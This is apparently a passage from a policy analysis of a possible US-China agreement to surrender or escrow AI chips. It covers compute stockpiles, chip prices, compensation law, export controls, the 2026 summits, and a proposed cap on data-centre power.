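Some evidence supports the reviewer's view. Fudan's analysis cites Stanford's finding that in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a benchmark based on which answers users prefer. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September summit, Chinese state media said Washington had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. State media would probably say this whatever China's leaders believed, so it is weak evidence of their private views.

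China is much further behind in chips than in AI models. Bessent said in November that its chip industry was "probably many years behind". If Chinese companies can still stay within months of the best American models, they might not lose much by surrendering some chips, and they wouldn't gain much from America surrendering some.

The terms would be hard for Beijing to accept. One-for-one reductions would increase the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and proportional cuts would keep it at about seven to one. The Communist Party teaches in its official history that foreign powers humiliated China for a century when it was weak and technologically backward, so a treaty that made China permanently second in AI would be especially embarrassing. The United States would have to give up about 10 million of its 12 million H100-equivalents to reach equal stockpiles without letting China build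 more.

China's leaders have some historical reason to wait until they catch up before accepting limits. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had caught up in numbers. Japan accepted a limit of 60% of American battleship tonnage in 1922, but resentment of the ratio grew, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty. Still, the treaty had limited battleships for more than a decade by then, which would be a long time in AI.

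### The price of a million chips

The cost of a million chips depends on the type of chip and the buyer. The best recent Chinese price comes from a university that bought two H200s in October 2026 for 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That is about $62,000 at 7 yuan to the dollar.

| Price used | Per chip | 1 million chips | 1 million H100-equivalents |
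|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at its 2022 launch | $34,000 | $34 billion | $34 billion |
| B200 | $37,000 | $37 billion | $15 billion |
| H200 in China, October 2026 | $62,000 | $62 billion | $62 billion |

The B200's price is the best guide to what an American company would pay to replace lost computing power. On these figures, the same amount of computing power costs about four times as much in China. The real difference is probably smaller, because a university buying two cards during a shortage surely pays more per card than Alibaba would for thousands. But Chinese companies can't legally import the B200, and they would struggle to replace the chips they gave up, whatever the price.

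For the American technology industry, $15 billion isn't a huge amount. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reports that five large American companies have committed more than $650 billion to AI infrastructure in 2026. Halving the American stockpile would cost much more than $15 billion, about $90 billion at the B200's price per unit of computing power or $200 billion at the H100's launch price.

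Unlike surplus warheads, most AI chips are private property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court ruled that this covers movable goods as well as land. Compensation is usually the market price, so a cloud company would be paid for its chips but not for the profits it lost by giving them up.

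The US government might argue that it owed the owners nothing because the chips were dangerous. In 1928 the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down diseased cedar trees that threatened apple orchards, without paying for the trees. In 1952 it refused to compensate oil companies for depots that the US Army had destroyed in Manila to keep them from the Japanese. But the argument would be weaker for a partial cut, because the government would be destroying some chips while letting identical ones keep running. It would be safer to assume that Congress would have to pay.

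The government could avoid many lawsuits by asking owners to name a price and buying from the lowest bidders. Owners of old or little-used chips would probably sell first. The price would rise as the government bought more chips, especially if factories had stopped making replacements.

Chip makers could gain from a small exchange. If the agreement didn't limit production, Nvidia would sell replacements to the companies that had received compensation. A production limit would cost Nvidia far more than the exchange. Cloud companies would have fewer chips to rent out but could charge AI developers more for each. Some cloud companies have borrowed against their chips, so part of the compensation would go to their lenders.

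In China, the loss would fall on state-owned telecom operators, local governments that have invested in computing centres, and internet companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. China's constitution also promises compensation for private property that the state takes, but owners have little chance of winning a serious dispute with the central government. Beijing could therefore collect chips from large companies more easily than Washington. It might have more trouble with local officials, whose careers depend on growth and who could quietly help a company withhold some of its chips.

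### Whose chips count?

Together, the United States and China have about 82% of the AI compute added since 2022. The remaining 18% would be around 3 million H100-equivalents, more than China has. If both countries cut their compute by 90% and nobody else did, they would have about 1.4 million H100-equivalents between them, less than half of what the rest of the world had.

Suppose an American company owns 10,000 chips in Malaysia and rents them to ByteDance. The chips are Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. If an agreement counted chips only by location, both countries could move chips abroad before it started. If it counted them by ownership, they could sell chips to friendly foreign firms and rent them back. Counting them by user would prevent both, but the user can change within hours, and inspectors would need access to rental contracts.

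The terms depend on whether the count includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of those chips reduces the ratio from nearly 7 to 1 to a little over 4 to 1.

The United States already considers who will use its chips when it restricts exports. On 16 November 2026 it issued rules barring advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which America doesn't allow China to buy, and an export lawyer told the site that the training may have happened abroad. If the rules work, China could lose about a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate without surrendering any chips. Chinese negotiators would probably want that loss to count towards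 China's side of a deal, and the Americans would probably refuse.

Host countries would also want something in return. Nvidia could lose customers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia under the new rules. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At about 1 kilowatt per H100, the campus could power 5 million H100s, more than twice China's current stockpile. The Emirates wouldn't want inspectors to take chips from it over a dispute between two other countries, but an exchange that left out the campus would be easy to evade. American allies such as Britain and Japan could reasonably object to giving up chips, since they have so few.

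### Chips for sale

While some writers proposed that the United States and China destroy chips, the two governments were arguing about how many more China could buy. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department changed its rules in January 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In May the department cleared about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. The chips had to pass through the United States, where the government would take a 25% cut, and The Next Web reports that an American laboratory had to verify each shipment.

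According to Fudan's analysis, these conditions made China worry about tampering and hidden back doors. The same worry would apply to chips in escrow if China expected to get them back.

China then blocked most of the sales itself. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing wouldn't approve large imports, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Their computing power would equal about a third of that of China's estimated stockpile. But Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October, enough for roughly 70,000 H200s at the H100's launch price, so the 600,000 figure may be too high, or Nvidia may have sold many of the chips earlier. ByteDance and Tencent did receive some chips, but most had to stay in Hong Kong, which can't power them,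 according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before.

These events show that both governments will accept large losses to keep control of chips. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the November rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, although Nvidia expects other customers to make up for it. Beijing left its companies short of computing power, and by late October the quoted price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China had about tripled in a year. However, each government accepted these losses to become stronger or less dependent on the other, while an exchange would require them to accept losses in order to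 make both sides weaker.

An exchange is less attractive to China while Nvidia chooses not to ship H200s there. American rules still allow licensed sales, but a Chinese company that surrendered an H200 would struggle to replace it. Beijing might therefore insist on handing over only Huawei chips, or ask Washington to relax its export controls as part of the deal.

### What the 2026 summits agreed

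Accounts of the May summit in Beijing seem to conflict on whether the two countries agreed to anything on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists agreements on aircraft, beef, soybeans and rare earths but doesn't mention AI. The Next Web reported that neither side had signed anything on AI. Yet on 19 May China's foreign ministry said that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists.

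The accounts are consistent if Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks but not on what the talks should produce. Later events support this. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) repeated a Reuters report that officials were arranging the first meeting. It is less clear what the leaders said about chips. Trump first told reporters that the subject hadn't come up, then that it had. His trade representative said export controls weren't a major topic.

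The two countries agreed to more at the September summit in Washington, where they set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Berkowitz notes that nobody had explained which incidents would count. Both governments confirmed the channel, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs.

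Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). The presidents plan to meet in Miami in mid-December.

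The published results of these summits do not mention surrendering, destroying or storing chips, and there is no public sign that either government has raised the idea. Officials may have discussed it privately, but the public debate has been entirely about what China may buy or rent.

Other government initiatives don't limit chips either. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The accord doesn't commit China to anything, but auditors already familiar with American data centres could later help count chips.

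On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the reporting of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A country could accept these principles without giving up any chips, but the G20 includes both rivals and several possible hosts for a neutral escrow site, so it would be a natural place to propose chip destruction or escrow.

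### Should safety talks include chips at all?

Many experts on US-China relations want to keep AI safety talks separate from bargaining over chips. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the two countries should use the new dialogue to exchange technical knowledge, not to negotiate arms control. For example, officials could compare how they test models for dangerous abilities without either side giving anything up. A 2024 meeting in Geneva went badly partly because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats.

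Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. He wants each country to make its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does. He also thinks the United States should walk away if China offers safety measures only in return for looser export controls, because half-hearted safety work wouldn't achieve much.

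This approach works well for testing models, because a country that makes its own models safer benefits even if its rival does nothing. It can't produce a chip exchange, because a country that destroys its chips alone mostly just falls behind. Sheehan's objection to bargaining is also weaker for chips, since a government's reluctance may lead to bad safety research but doesn't make its shredded chips any more usable.

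Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, hopes the safety talks between the two countries will lead to some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on America's. But he also wants tighter export controls and would keep those controls out of the talks. His position would be hard to reconcile with a deal in which America gives up chips of its own.

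### A cap on new data centres

A limit on data-centre power might be easier to agree on. In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* (2026), the American venture capitalist Albert Wenger proposes that the United States and China negotiate how many more gigawatts of data centres each may build. He expects even such a crude limit to cause a significant delay, because he thinks self-improving AI will need huge amounts of new capacity.

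Governments would declare their large data centres, inspectors would visit them, and accountants would track chips and memory through the supply chain. He compares this to inspecting nuclear sites and thinks it would be easier, because satellites can see a gigawatt data centre and its heat. That is true of the largest sites, but much less so of the many small ones where a country could hide chips.

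Nobody would have to give up anything they already owned, so governments wouldn't have to compensate owners for destroyed chips. Wenger thinks AI companies would benefit too. He says their customers are years from using everything current models can do, while the companies spend more and more on data centres because none dares to stop alone. A joint limit would give their income time to catch up with their spending. He accepts that it would probably make the stock market fall, but thinks a fall now would be better than a larger one later.

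If the companies agreed that customers were years behind, they would presumably be less eager to build. They may be wrong, or trapped in a race as Wenger says, but they would still lobby against the cap. The cap would hurt chip makers more than a small exchange would, because they would lose future sales.

An equal allowance of new power would lower the ratio of American to Chinese computing capacity, whereas an equal surrender of chips would raise it. Suppose the American stockpile uses 12 gigawatts and the Chinese one uses 2. If each country adds 2 gigawatts, the ratio falls from 6 to 1 to 3.5 to 1. China should therefore like this arrangement much better than a one-for-one exchange, and the United States should like it less. But China has plenty of electricity and too few chips, so it might not be able to fill its allowance, in which case the cap would mainly restrict the United States.

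A power cap also gets weaker as chips improve. A B200 uses up to 1,000 watts and an H100 up to 700, but the B200 does about 2.5 times as much computation. An owner who replaced H100s with B200s could therefore get about 75% more computing power from the same electricity. To keep computing power constant, the two countries would have to limit chips too, or keep lowering the cap.

Wenger would let other countries build more data centres to serve their own people. This gives them a reason to join, which a two-sided exchange doesn't. The extra data centres would need rules about who could rent them, or American and Chinese companies would soon be the main customers.

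### What might change their minds

A frightening advance in AI has already led the two governments to agree to talks once. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company wouldn't release the model publicly. Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue about five weeks later. A serious accident could make both governments consider much stronger measures, especially if it harmed both countries and clearly came from AI that neither could control. An accident that looked like an attack by one country on the other would probably speed up the AI race.

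More equal stockpiles would also make a deal easier to accept. If China had as many chips as the United States, a one-for-one exchange would cut both stockpiles by the same proportion, and neither side would have to accept having fewer chips than the other. But American policy aims to prevent China from catching up, and if it did catch up, there would be far more chips to destroy.

Politics will probably make the United States and China less likely to accept such an agreement in the next few months. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 unless they extend it. China Money Network quotes an analyst who expects Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls. China has threatened countermeasures over the November rules.

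If the governments wanted to try an exchange, they could start with the H200s in Hong Kong. Inspectors could count and test 10,000 of them and move them into escrow in a third country, along with 10,000 from the United States. China would be giving up chips that it has so far refused to import, so the United States would want to contribute idle chips too, perhaps some that Nvidia had made for China and not yet shipped. The trial would not slow either country's AI projects, but it would cost under a billion dollars at the H100's launch price, and the inspectors would learn which of their procedures worked.
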